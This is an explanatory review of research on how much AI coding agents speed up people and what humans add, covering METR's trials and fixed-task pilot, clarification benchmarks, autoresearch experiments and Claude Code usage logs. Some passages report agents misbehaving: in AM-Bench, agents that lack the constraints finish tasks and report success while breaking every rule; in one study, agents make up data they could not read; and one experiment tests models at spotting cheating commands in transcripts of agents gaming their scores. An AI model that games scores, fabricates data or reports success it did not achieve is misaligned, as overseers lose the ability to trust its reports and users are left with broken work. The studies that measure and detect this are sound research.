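In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026), an outside analyst, estimated how much the missing data could affect the result. The estimated time saving from AI was 6% across all the published tasks. It was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Estimates for individual developers reached 25%. TFD calculated that the overall saving would be about 20% if half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing and these resembled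 the ones with the largest savings in the data.

TFD presents this as a rough exercise, without confidence intervals, and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large contrast. The 20% isn't an upper limit, because AI might have shortened some withheld tasks tenfold, and the published data can't show whether it would have. The better-supported finding is that developers' forecasts were somewhat informative about where AI helps. An engineer who knows which tasks to give an agent contributes that judgment, but an experiment that assigns AI at random removes the choice.

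### Which tasks to count

Some developers in the second trial said they had begun to attempt different kinds of work because agents were good at it. When people change what they work on, a single number can no longer describe how much AI speeds them up. In a note on task substitution, METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on old tasks (those people would do without AI), uplift on new tasks (those they choose once they have it) and uplift in value.

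In the note's example, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and code changes, each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up documents. With the same split, the engineer goes from producing four of each per day to four documents and eight code changes. With AI, the old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Without AI, the new day's work would take 12 hours, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value is between these figures and depends on how well code changes can substitute for documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

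The three figures differ more as AI's advantage becomes more uneven. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the same reasoning gives 67% for old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that someone does only because AI has made it quick. If an agent writes a week-long program overnight, that counts as a large time saving even if nobody would have paid for a week of work on it. Deciding whether the program is worth having is prioritization, so a team judged only on time saved can be rewarded for prioritizing badly.

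### METR's fixed-task pilot

In February METR listed six options for further research: shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay; observational data; questionnaires; tests of agents alone; assigning AI access by developer instead of by task; and giving every participant the same task. Assigning access by developer would stop people from withholding tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would be even less willing to join. Observational work in METR's *Notes* includes an analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its technical staff and a study that separates human from agent contributions to a public contest to train a small language model quickly.

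METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot that gave every participant the same task and required no one to work without AI. The task was to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training on new data. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active human time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight.

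The speedup is a ratio of human hours at equal performance. Write Q_F(t) for the average performance of people with Fable 5 after t active hours, and Q_O(t) for people with Opus 4.6. The first step is to find the time t* at which

Q_F(t*) = Q_O(8)

The speedup is then 8 / t*, here 8 / 4.4, or about 1.8. It does not directly measure how much faster the scripts became. Work of this kind often yields its largest gains early, so a small difference in later results can correspond to a large difference in hours. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 cut the script's running time by 40% in the first 4.4 hours and by 45% after eight, while people with Fable 5 cut it by 45% in 4.4 hours. The speedup is 1.8, although the groups are only five percentage points apart at 4.4 hours. Comparing the groups at another level of performance could give a different ratio.

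This design avoids most of what went wrong in the second trial. Everyone could use a capable agent, so nobody had a reason to refuse, and participants could not hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. Counting active hours also settles how to treat the time an agent runs while its user does something else, since that time isn't counted. This favours models that can work for long stretches without a user.

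Both groups had AI, so 1.8 is the speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5. Calculating the speedup from no AI to Fable 5 would require knowing how long people need without any AI. If they needed 16 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, Fable 5 would have sped them up by 16 / 4.4, or 3.6 times. Speedups between successive models can be multiplied only if each comparison uses the same task and the same level of performance.

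Giving every participant the same task also removes some of the human work from the experiment. The task resembles the slow training script described earlier, except that METR had already decided that the script deserved a day's effort and that running time was the measure of success. Participants could not discover that a different fault was holding up three colleagues. They could still contribute premise checks and research taste, by choosing which changes to try first. The agent could do much of the grounding itself by timing the script to see whether a change had worked. On ordinary projects, where someone must choose the goal and a good measure may not exist, both the speedup and the human share of the work could be quite different. METR labels the note an unpolished update that has had less review than its research posts. The pilot covered only one task and two models, so it provides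 better evidence that the method is workable than of how Fable 5 affects researchers' work in general.

### Longer work outside software trials

In March 2026, Anthropic's economics team began a trial with social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents (*Can coding agents accelerate social science?*, 2026). The team gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

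One possible explanation is that agents speed up the early part of a project and leave the slow part to people, including deciding what the results mean and whether they hold up. Six months is also a short time to start and finish a social science paper, so a longer follow-up might find more completed papers. The two groups also differed only modestly in their use of AI. In the group with access, 42% used it for analysis and 34% for data cleaning, compared with 35% and 25% of the control group. If access changed the habits of only about one researcher in ten, even a large effect on those people would look small in the average.

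Anthropic also followed researchers who had chosen to adopt coding agents. They produced more research than non-adopters, and an automated grader gave their work higher marks. Randomly assigned access did not produce extra output within six months, so a comparison of users with non-users would have credited the agents with a gain that the trial did not find. Early adopters may have been more productive to begin with, though they had also had longer to learn the tools.

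Another comparison became possible when a US export control directive cut off every customer's access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026, leaving Claude Opus 4.8 as the strongest model available to them. Opus 4.8 scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) tracked the merge rate of Fable 5 users, the share of their proposed code changes that went into the project, before, during and after the suspension. It then subtracted the change over the same period among developers who had never used Fable 5. This isolates the effect of losing the model if the two groups' merge rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is a stronger assumption than a randomized trial needs. The paper also examined eight other model upgrades between February and September, in which developers chose when to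 switch. It concluded that the higher-scoring models did not get more work done.

The flat merge rate can be consistent with a speedup of 1.8 because the two studies measured different things. METR held the quality of the result constant and measured the hours. A merge rate records whether a change was acceptable, however much work it took. If a developer reads a weaker model's output more carefully and repairs more of it before submitting, the merge rate stays level because the person is doing more. The merge rate could therefore have stayed flat even if the human contribution was large and grew during the suspension. The flat rate could also mean that the two models were about equally useful for everyday changes.

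### One speedup, several human roles

The pilot's result has the same ambiguity. A person may need 4.4 hours with Fable 5 because they have to keep correcting its mistakes, or because they need four hours of study to work out the one thing to tell it. They might also spend the 4.4 hours watching an agent that needs no help. The table gives invented results for each of these cases, measured as the cut in the script's running time. In every case, the participant with Fable 5 reaches a 45% cut in 4.4 hours. If people with Opus 4.6 need eight hours to reach the same cut, the speedup is 1.8 in every row.

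| What the participant does for 4.4 hours | Participant with agent | Agent alone | Agent alone, starting from the participant's best instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the agent every few minutes | 45% | 5% | 10% |
| Studies the script, then writes one decisive instruction | 45% | 5% | 45% |
| Watches an agent that needs no help | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The participant who makes constant corrections and the one who writes the decisive instruction each contribute 40 percentage points, but only the first has to be there throughout. The second could have written the instruction in advance and left the run unattended. The participant who only watches contributes nothing. The speedup doesn't distinguish these cases, but a company needs to know which one applies to decide whether it can leave its agents alone.

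A person can also improve an agent's work with a single sentence, which takes very little time. *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, 2026) describes an example from Ethan Mollick, a management professor who had early access to Fable 5. He asked for an interactive map showing how far a traveller can get from various cities in a given time. The agent worked for several hours, started other agents to help with the research, and collected more than 2,200 flights along with rail timetables and road speeds. Mollick noticed that the map had only estimated times for remote places such as Greenland. He told the agent to get actual ones, and it then found out how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island.

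Mollick had spotted a gap that remained after several hours of automated work and testing. But his first prompt had already asked for real data, so his correction only repeated the specification. A second agent told to compare the map with the original request might have caught the same gap. Mollick didn't try this, so we can't tell from his account how much he contributed. He also writes that the agent made hundreds of small choices he had no chance to weigh in on, so he would have missed any errors among them however good his judgement was.

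### Cyborg designs

Researchers planning such experiments sometimes call a person working with an AI a "cyborg" and the human contribution, HAI − AI, the "cyborg gap". The table lists four proposed comparisons, each for a different question.

| Comparison | What it measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI and person with the latest AI | Total uplift | Few people will still work without AI |
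| Person with an older model and person with a newer one | Uplift from one model to the next | Companies train new models on the kinds of task engineers already do, so such tasks can exaggerate the gain |
| Person with an agent and agent alone | Human contribution | People vary widely in skill |
| Expert with an agent and novice with an agent | What expertise adds | The novice must not get help from an expert |

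METR's 2025 trials made the first comparison, and the November pilot made the second. For the first, researchers could reuse old timings of people doing tasks unaided, such as those METR collected for its time horizons, instead of recruiting new people. But agents now finish most of those tasks alone, which leaves little room for a person to improve the result.

A study like the pilot could add the third comparison by giving Fable 5 the same script and as much running time as it had with a participant, but no participant. This would show whether a person was needed, but not whether that person had to know anything, since a novice who types "keep going" every hour might do just as well. To test that, the study could pair both experts and novices with the same model. If both groups do equally well and beat the agent alone, the benefit comes from having someone there, and a harness could probably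 provide it. If only the experts beat the agent alone, the benefit depends on their knowledge.

To tell the participant who corrects constantly from the one who finds a decisive instruction, researchers could take the best instruction that any participant wrote and give it to a fresh agent at the start, with nobody following up. Another option is to limit the person's time. If V(h) is the average result when a person may spend h active hours, then

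(V(h₂) − V(h₁)) / (h₂ − h₁)

is the value of each additional human hour between h₁ and h₂. For someone making a steady stream of corrections it stays high to the end. For an agent that needs only a brief and obvious instruction, it falls to nearly zero after the first few minutes. The agent must get the same running time whatever the limit on the person, or the calculation will credit people with improvements that come from letting the agent run longer.

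Differences between people make these trials expensive. In METR's first trial, each developer worked both with and without AI, so a fast developer lowered the average time in both conditions. In a study where everyone does the same task, people can't repeat it without remembering the answer, so each person works in only one condition, and one group may get more of the fast people by chance. Suppose that people typically work at between half and double the average speed, which corresponds to a standard deviation of ln 2 in the logarithm of their times. With ten people per group, a measured twofold speedup would have a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 3.7. With 50 per group, the interval would narrow to between 1.5 and 2.6. At the $150 an hour that METR paid in early 2025, 50 people working eight hours each cost $60,000 per group. Testing the agent alone requires no participants, and researchers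 can repeat the run as often as their computing budget allows.

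## Experiments that supply or withhold one human input

Most experiments that vary a single human input concern specification, because researchers can easily delete a detail from a written task and offer it later. Many use a language model to play the person.

### Vague requests and the chance to ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a clear description helps agents. The researchers took 500 software issues with complete descriptions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o shorten each one until the crucial details were gone. Agents then worked from the full description, the short one, or the short one with instructions to question the user. GPT-4o played the user and had the full description.

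Asking the simulated user questions raised the number of issues solved by up to 74% compared with the short description alone. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with the full description, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The design favours asking because the simulated user also had information on which files needed changing, and because the short descriptions were vaguer than most vague issues in real projects, which tend to include error messages and snippets of code.

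Many agents asked no questions when they were free to choose. Under a neutral instruction, Sonnet 4 asked nothing on 44% of the vague issues. Telling it that questions were critical to success cut this to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three instructions tested. Sonnet 4 explored the code first and averaged four questions, while Qwen, when forced to ask, needed six to get about the same information.

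*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed one or two details from longer tasks and ran the same agents with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The table shows the percentage of tasks an agent completed in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests the use of outside tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests software repair.

| Agent and tasks | Full request | Details missing | Details missing, can ask | Attempts with a question |
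|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, MCP-Atlas | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-Bench Pro | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SWE-Bench Pro | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

The values in the first column are high because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that leading models could already solve. The other columns show that an available user doesn't help if the agent asks no questions. Asking more questions also has diminishing returns. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions on MCP-Atlas when told that the user was sitting beside it, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. It kept about two thirds of the improvement with fewer than half the questions.

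An agent may be well into a long task before it discovers that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks, each containing three to five gaps, most of which become apparent as the agent explores. When given every answer at the start, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for the answers, it solved 39% of the database tasks and 9% of the software tasks.

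The collapse is so large partly because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps. If it noticed each gap independently, it would notice all four in a typical task only 14% of the time (0.61⁴). Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts would be 36%, close to the 39% it achieved. These results show how badly agents ask, but they don't show how often ordinary work requires a question, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking.

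### Goals, context and rules

The kind of information missing matters as much as the amount. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 short tasks, with a limit of five minutes per run. They made the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints ambiguous or absent. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed all the original constraints, including any removed from the request. With full information, 76.5% of runs succeeded.

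| Unclear part of the request | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing | Estimated success when missing, if questions got answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the last column is a calculation. If C is 1 for a run in which the agent asked and 0 otherwise, J is the run's actual result, and F is the same agent's average result on that task with full information, the estimated result is

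(1 − C)J + CF

This optimistically assumes that one question can restore everything the request left out, but the estimate for missing constraints still barely changes. Agents without the constraints finished 77.5% of their runs, slightly more than with full information, but every finished run broke a rule. An agent that doesn't know what to produce often has a reason to stop and ask, while one that doesn't know a database is off limits can finish the job and report success. People therefore can't rely on agents to ask about constraints and have to volunteer them.

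None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may ask more readily. The tests also have no arm in which a person works alone, so they can't detect synergy.

### How detailed direction has to be

On open-ended work, a person often has to decide what the task is. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, asked an agent built on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for research agents. Over ten rounds, the agent wrote tasks, watched other agents attempt them, and revised them. A panel of automated judges rejected invalid versions. Valid benchmarks were considered better if agents scored lower on them, because a benchmark that every agent passes provides little information about their abilities.

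When the agent chose the subject itself, the three models that attempted each version scored 80 to 90 out of 100. When a human told the agent in one sentence to measure whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism, the models scored 81 to 84. When the human gave it a detailed specification and hand-picked source material, they scored 39 to 51. Claude Opus 5, which attempted only the final versions, scored 98 with no direction, 83 with one sentence and 66 with detailed direction, so the single sentence may have helped more than the other models' scores suggest.

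The comparison is based on very few runs. Li and colleagues ran the undirected condition once, and each benchmark had only ten tasks. The detailed condition also changed both the instructions and the sources, so their effects can't be separated. On a second subject, Opus 5 scored only six points lower with detailed direction than with one sentence of direction.

### Correction while the agent works

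Li and colleagues also ran a cleaner test of human correction. One run had stalled after five rounds, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. They copied the run, gave one copy three instructions and let the other continue without them. The instructions were to set the solver a job lasting several hours, to build the task from complete files instead of excerpts, and to grade the repaired program by how it behaved. Muse Spark scored 64 on the best benchmark from the guided copy and 88 on the best from the other. For a model that had played no part in the revisions, the gap between the two benchmarks was 35 points.

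Because the copies shared the same history, nothing before the split can explain the difference. Chance after the split could explain some of it, since there was only one continuation of each kind. *RSI-Master* (2026) describes a similar split in a system that improves a language model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest. The run with expert guidance reached 26.67% and the original stayed at 23.33%, a difference equal to one of the contest's 30 questions.

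Experiments with real people are rarer. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent on travel plans, literature reviews or data analysis. Participants preferred the joint result to that of an agent working alone in 86% of travel cases, 66% of literature reviews and 74% of data analyses. They were judging work they had helped to produce, and the lone agent had seen only their opening request. Their preference therefore reflects both their corrections and any wishes they expressed later.

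The benefit is less clear in the same study's simulated arm, where GPT-4o played the user. When the agent had a user and a planning step, the average quality of finished travel plans rose from 0.59 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the share of plans finished within the step limit fell from 87% to 74%, whereas real participants finished every session. If an unfinished plan counts as zero, average quality in the simulated arm fell slightly, from 0.52 to 0.49.

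Tests with simulated users can understate what people add, because real people push a stalled job to completion. They can also overstate it, because a simulated user in a clarification test has the right answer, gives it at once and never changes it, while a real user may be in a meeting or have forgotten why a rule exists. Shao and colleagues found that the kinds of failure were similar in their real and simulated sessions, with a rank correlation of 0.80. That supports using simulations to find an agent's weaknesses, but not to estimate how much a person contributes.

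The timing of help also matters. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that takes a machine-learning idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. They ran it on ten topics with different amounts of human input, scored each valid paper from 1 to 10, and accepted those that scored at least 5.

| Human input | Valid papers (of 10) | Average score | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
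| None | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Three points before the experiments | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Three points after the experiments | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Six points, before and after | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Approval at every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Early input alone added 0.25 points and late input alone about one point, but together they added more than three. Liu and colleagues explain that early advice made experiments feasible, for instance by cutting one design from 240 combinations to 60, while late advice kept the paper's claims within its results. A paper needs both, because it fails if the experiment never worked or if the claims are inflated. When inputs depend on each other in this way, removing them one at a time credits each with the same gain.

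Some of that gain might be available without a person. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues ran the system three times per topic with no human input and kept the best paper for each topic. Those papers scored 5.62 on average, which closes about half of the gap between no human input and human input at six points. The comparison is rough because keeping the best of three selects for lucky scores.

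People may help most when a run is failing. *PaperClaw* (2026) reports that one guided paper and one unguided paper, on different topics, both scored 7.0, while an unguided draft that never got past a feasibility check scored 3.0. Three papers are too few to establish this, but the scores are consistent with the stalled run that Li and colleagues rescued.

### What the 68.7% gain measures

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, 2025) reports that teaming people with agents improved efficiency by 68.7%. The figure measures time in a data analysis demonstration. An agent called Manus had failed because it got stuck finding the files. After a person went through the folders and collected the files, the agent completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone.

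The agent alone produced no usable result, so the quality of the result depended entirely on the person's contribution. The person fetched files, which might have been unnecessary if the agent had had better access or a better search tool.

The main part of the study compared 48 workers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks. Agents took 88% less time on tasks that both they and the workers completed, but their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and when they couldn't read data, they sometimes made it up. Workers who used AI for a single step were 24.3% faster than those who used none, while workers who had it do the entire task were 17.7% slower. Only about a quarter of the workers' sessions involved AI, and three quarters of those used it for single steps, so the slowdown was measured in only about three sessions. The workers also chose how to use AI, and those who gave it the entire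 task may have been less skilled.

### False premises

Fewer experiments test whether false premises are caught than test missing details. The closest are the contradictions in HiL-Bench, which make up 22% of its gaps. One request is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south. The agent must notice that the two statements can't both be true before it can ask which is wrong. The main results combine contradictions with missing and ambiguous details, so they don't give a separate rate for false premises.

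One topic in *AutoResearchClaw* is a harder case because the request contained no contradiction. The system had to compare ways of estimating a model's accuracy from small samples. Without human input, it wrote a complete paper in which all eight methods had an error of zero. The premise that the experiment could tell the methods apart was false. An automatic check of the paper's numbers found no fault because the zeros were real measurements.

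When humans gave input, they required the system to check whether the methods gave different outcomes, and the final paper reported differences. That advice came alongside other guidance, so its separate effect is unknown. The system's standing instructions already called for a small trial run to detect identical scores, but this did not prevent the failure, so the advice may be harder to automate than it seems.

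A second model can do some of this checking. In the benchmark experiment by Li and colleagues, the automated judges found answers that had leaked into files the solver could read, and a cited book chapter whose saved copy was only a website's home page. But models are less reliable at checking long records of work. Li and colleagues also asked models to find the cheating commands in 169 transcripts of research runs in which an agent had cheated to raise its score. Most of the cheating was planted. A typical transcript had 264 commands, of which one was part of the cheating. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false alarms. No people attempted the task, so the result doesn't show whether a person would do better.

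### Research taste

Experts may not be good at predicting which research ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed 25 experts pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had performed better. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on past results and could look up papers was right 64.4% of the time. Models without that training, such as o3, did no better than chance on the full test.

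This is a narrow test of taste, because researchers normally judge ideas in their own specialty, after talking to colleagues and running small trials. They also choose among many ideas, most of which are never published. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a person will choose better than an agent.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers ideas written by either experts or a language model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the project, and reviewers scored the resulting papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Expert reviewers had scored the AI's ideas higher before execution, but those scores fell significantly more afterwards, and on many measures the human ideas then scored higher. This suggests that the experts were better at writing ideas than the AI, but that expert reviewers were less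 reliable at judging ideas before anyone had tried them.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compares agents' ideas and experiment designs with those in 152 human papers to see whether agents make the same choices as researchers. The score measures resemblance to what people did, so an agent with a better idea than the original team would lose points.

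*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two projects that suggest where human judgement still has a role. Agents did all the engineering, and people helped only with logistics. An expert's main criticism of one project was that it wasn't clear why the subject mattered. The other was criticised for generalising too far from limited experiments, a weakness the agent also noted in its final review.

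In *Pando* (2026), an agent developed methods for working out how other models make decisions. People sent it 22 messages over 25.5 hours, many of them about permissions, record-keeping or restarting the agent. None pointed to any of its nine breakthroughs. But after the agent had spent almost four hours on small adjustments, a suggestion to try radical approaches ended a plateau. Another suggestion led the agent to test a method it had already considered and set aside, and the test confirmed that the method didn't help. The first suggestion may have saved hours and the second took up some time, but nobody can tell how much without a parallel run.

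### When people lower the result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the 2024 meta-analysis that defined synergy, covers 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The pair tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone was better. Losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as classifying an image, and results were better in tasks where people created something.

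Most of those experiments predate coding agents, and in many of them a person saw an AI's recommendation before giving a final answer. Writing software is a creative task, but much of supervising an agent is deciding whether to accept its work, so the warning still applies.

A simple calculation shows why help can turn into harm as agents improve. Suppose an agent's work is right with probability a. A reviewer repairs a share s of the wrong results and spoils a share q of the right ones. The pair then succeeds with probability

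a(1 − q) + (1 − a)s

Review raises the success rate above a, the agent's rate without review, only if s/q is greater than a/(1 − a), where s is the share of errors the reviewer repairs and q is the share of good work the reviewer spoils. A reviewer who repairs 30% of errors and spoils 5% of good work raises the success rate of an agent that is right half the time from 50% to 62.5%. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, the same reviewer lowers the rate to 88.5%, because there are fewer errors to repair and more good work to spoil. The earlier estimate of what a person adds by catching errors assumed that q was zero.

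The experiment by Liu and colleagues may show this effect. Approval at every stage produced lower scores than input at six points, which they attribute to approvals that added noise but no information. The sample is too small to settle it, since the difference between seven of eight papers accepted and five of ten could easily be chance.

A person and an AI agent are most likely to do better together than either would alone when each has something the other lacks, as when a user knows what a program should do but can't write it. A reviewer with the same information as the agent and less skill has nothing the agent lacks, and would do better to accept more of its work.

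### Which effects researchers have measured

Specification has the best-supported effect. In several experiments with different models, withholding details greatly lowered success and supplying them recovered much of the loss, though nearly all of these experiments used simulated users. Correcting the AI during a run produced large gains in a few comparisons, but the corrections often included new information about what the user wanted.

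For grounding checks and premise checks, experiments have measured what agents miss, but not how much the result improves when a person supplies only the check. They have also measured the accuracy of research taste, which is unimpressive when experts judge other people's ideas, but not its effect on an agent's results. Measuring that effect would require comparing identical agents, some carrying out an idea an expert chose and others an idea they chose themselves. None of these experiments measures the effect of prioritization, because each gives the agent a single project, with nothing to postpone or drop.

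## Logs of everyday work with coding agents

Logs of everyday work come from real people working on their own projects, unlike most of the experiments on single inputs. They show which decisions people keep for themselves, how often they step in and what they write when they do. They are more useful for describing this involvement than for measuring its value.

### Who makes which decisions

In June 2026 Anthropic published a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, involving about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, labelled each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

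These shares don't account for the importance of each decision, so dropping a whole feature may count no more than rewording an error message. They also don't show who came up with the options. In Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy, the most common reason Claude Code stopped during a task was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). A user who picks one of three options has made a planning decision, but the agent came up with the options.

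Claude Code can set out a plan before it changes any files. Many users evidently read the plan and object before the agent has written any code, when corrections are easiest. In *SWE-chat*, the collection of real coding sessions, the step that ends this planning phase makes up 0.1% of the agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupted.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a similar division of labour among its own researchers. It sorted the text its agents produced by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal share of that text. The amount of text is a poor measure of planning, though, because a decision to stop an experiment takes one sentence, while the code for the experiment may run to thousands of lines. Researchers also plan in meetings, which the agents' logs don't record.

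### How long agents run between human inputs

Most agent turns, measured from the user's message until the agent stops, are short. In Anthropic's February study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 25 minutes or so in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, though this figure later fell somewhat. In *SWE-chat*, which runs to September 2026, the median was about 20 seconds and the longest 0.1% lasted at least 55 minutes.

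The longest turns grew smoothly in length, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than users give them. That may be right, but many turns would be short however capable the agent was, because the job is small, such as fixing a spelling mistake.

Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Users who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, but those who let the agent run have to watch for trouble and stop it, as 57% of the developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reported doing. Experienced users may also interrupt more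 because they take on harder work.

Watching agents becomes difficult when one person runs several. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for about 25 hours per workday of human labour, or 3.1 agent-workdays of eight hours each. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, about four times as much as in early July. Willison (2026) guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

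The ratio limits how closely people can supervise. A researcher who spent all day watching one agent at a time would see less than a third of the work. The ratio doesn't measure output, because an agent stuck in a loop also adds running time.

### Time saved by running several agents

METR (2026) estimated how much time agents save, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. METR divided that estimate by the time the person actually spent, which it measured by counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The resulting ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

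Staff who ran more agents at once tended to save more time. The person with the highest time-savings factor, 11.6, ran 2.3 main agents at once on average and used Claude Code for more than 11 hours a day. The person with the lowest, 2.1, almost always ran one agent at a time and used it for little more than an hour a day. The first person writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the work before an agent starts. Some of his agents then run for one to three hours or longer while he starts others.

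This way of working shifts the human contribution to the beginning, and counting interventions misses it. In the most extreme transcript, two human messages started an evaluation of 23 software tools against a written specification. The model estimated this work at 785 minutes, 196 times as long as the person had spent. In other transcripts with very high ratios, the agent made large changes from finished plans, and the time spent on a plan didn't count toward the session that used it.

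METR regards the factors as soft upper bounds on the true productivity gain. People use agents where they expect them to help, and do some tasks only because an agent makes them easy. One staff member reviewed eight code changes and judged that three and a half (one counted as half) would not have happened without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated time. In an Anthropic survey, 132 of the company's engineers and researchers estimated that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. The model also tended to overestimate how long people would take. Several METR staff estimated their own speedup over a few days, and every estimate was below the calculated factor.

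The ten-minute windows create another bias. If someone reads an agent's code for half an hour before replying, only the window with the reply counts. Grounding checks often consist of this kind of silent work, so the method underestimates the time people spend on them.

### Expertise and success

Anthropic's June study also examined which users get good results. The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python rates as an expert if they can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the case it gets wrong, while a senior engineer asking their first question about an unfamiliar language rates as a beginner.

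Agents did more per instruction for experts. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while a typical expert prompt led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts also succeeded more often. "Verified success" in the table means the model classified the user's goal as achieved and found at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. A session "hit trouble" if it contained clear evidence of failure, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts, or a frustrated user.

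| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

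Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate. Knowing how to program matters less than knowing the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

Anthropic adjusted these rates by comparing only sessions that matched on type of work, estimated value, month, subject and whether the user worked in software. So the gap isn't simply because experts bring different kinds of work or joined later, when the models were better. But the controls can't capture everything. For example, an expert's project may already have a good test suite, which would help the agent regardless of who was using it.

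A bigger problem is that the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript and partly from the same events. The expertise rating depends on how precisely users give directions, what they ask the agent to verify, and whether they correct the agent or the agent corrects them. A user who asks for tests therefore looks more expert and also makes the transcript more likely to contain passing tests, which count as a hard sign of success.

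This overlap alone could produce a gap as large as the one in the table. Suppose novices and experts both achieve their goal in 60% of sessions. If half of the experts' successes leave a hard sign but only a quarter of the novices' do, verified success will be 30% for experts and 15% for novices. The result of a session can also affect the user's rating. If a project fails because the user misunderstood the problem, the agent will probably have corrected the user along the way, which lowers the rating.

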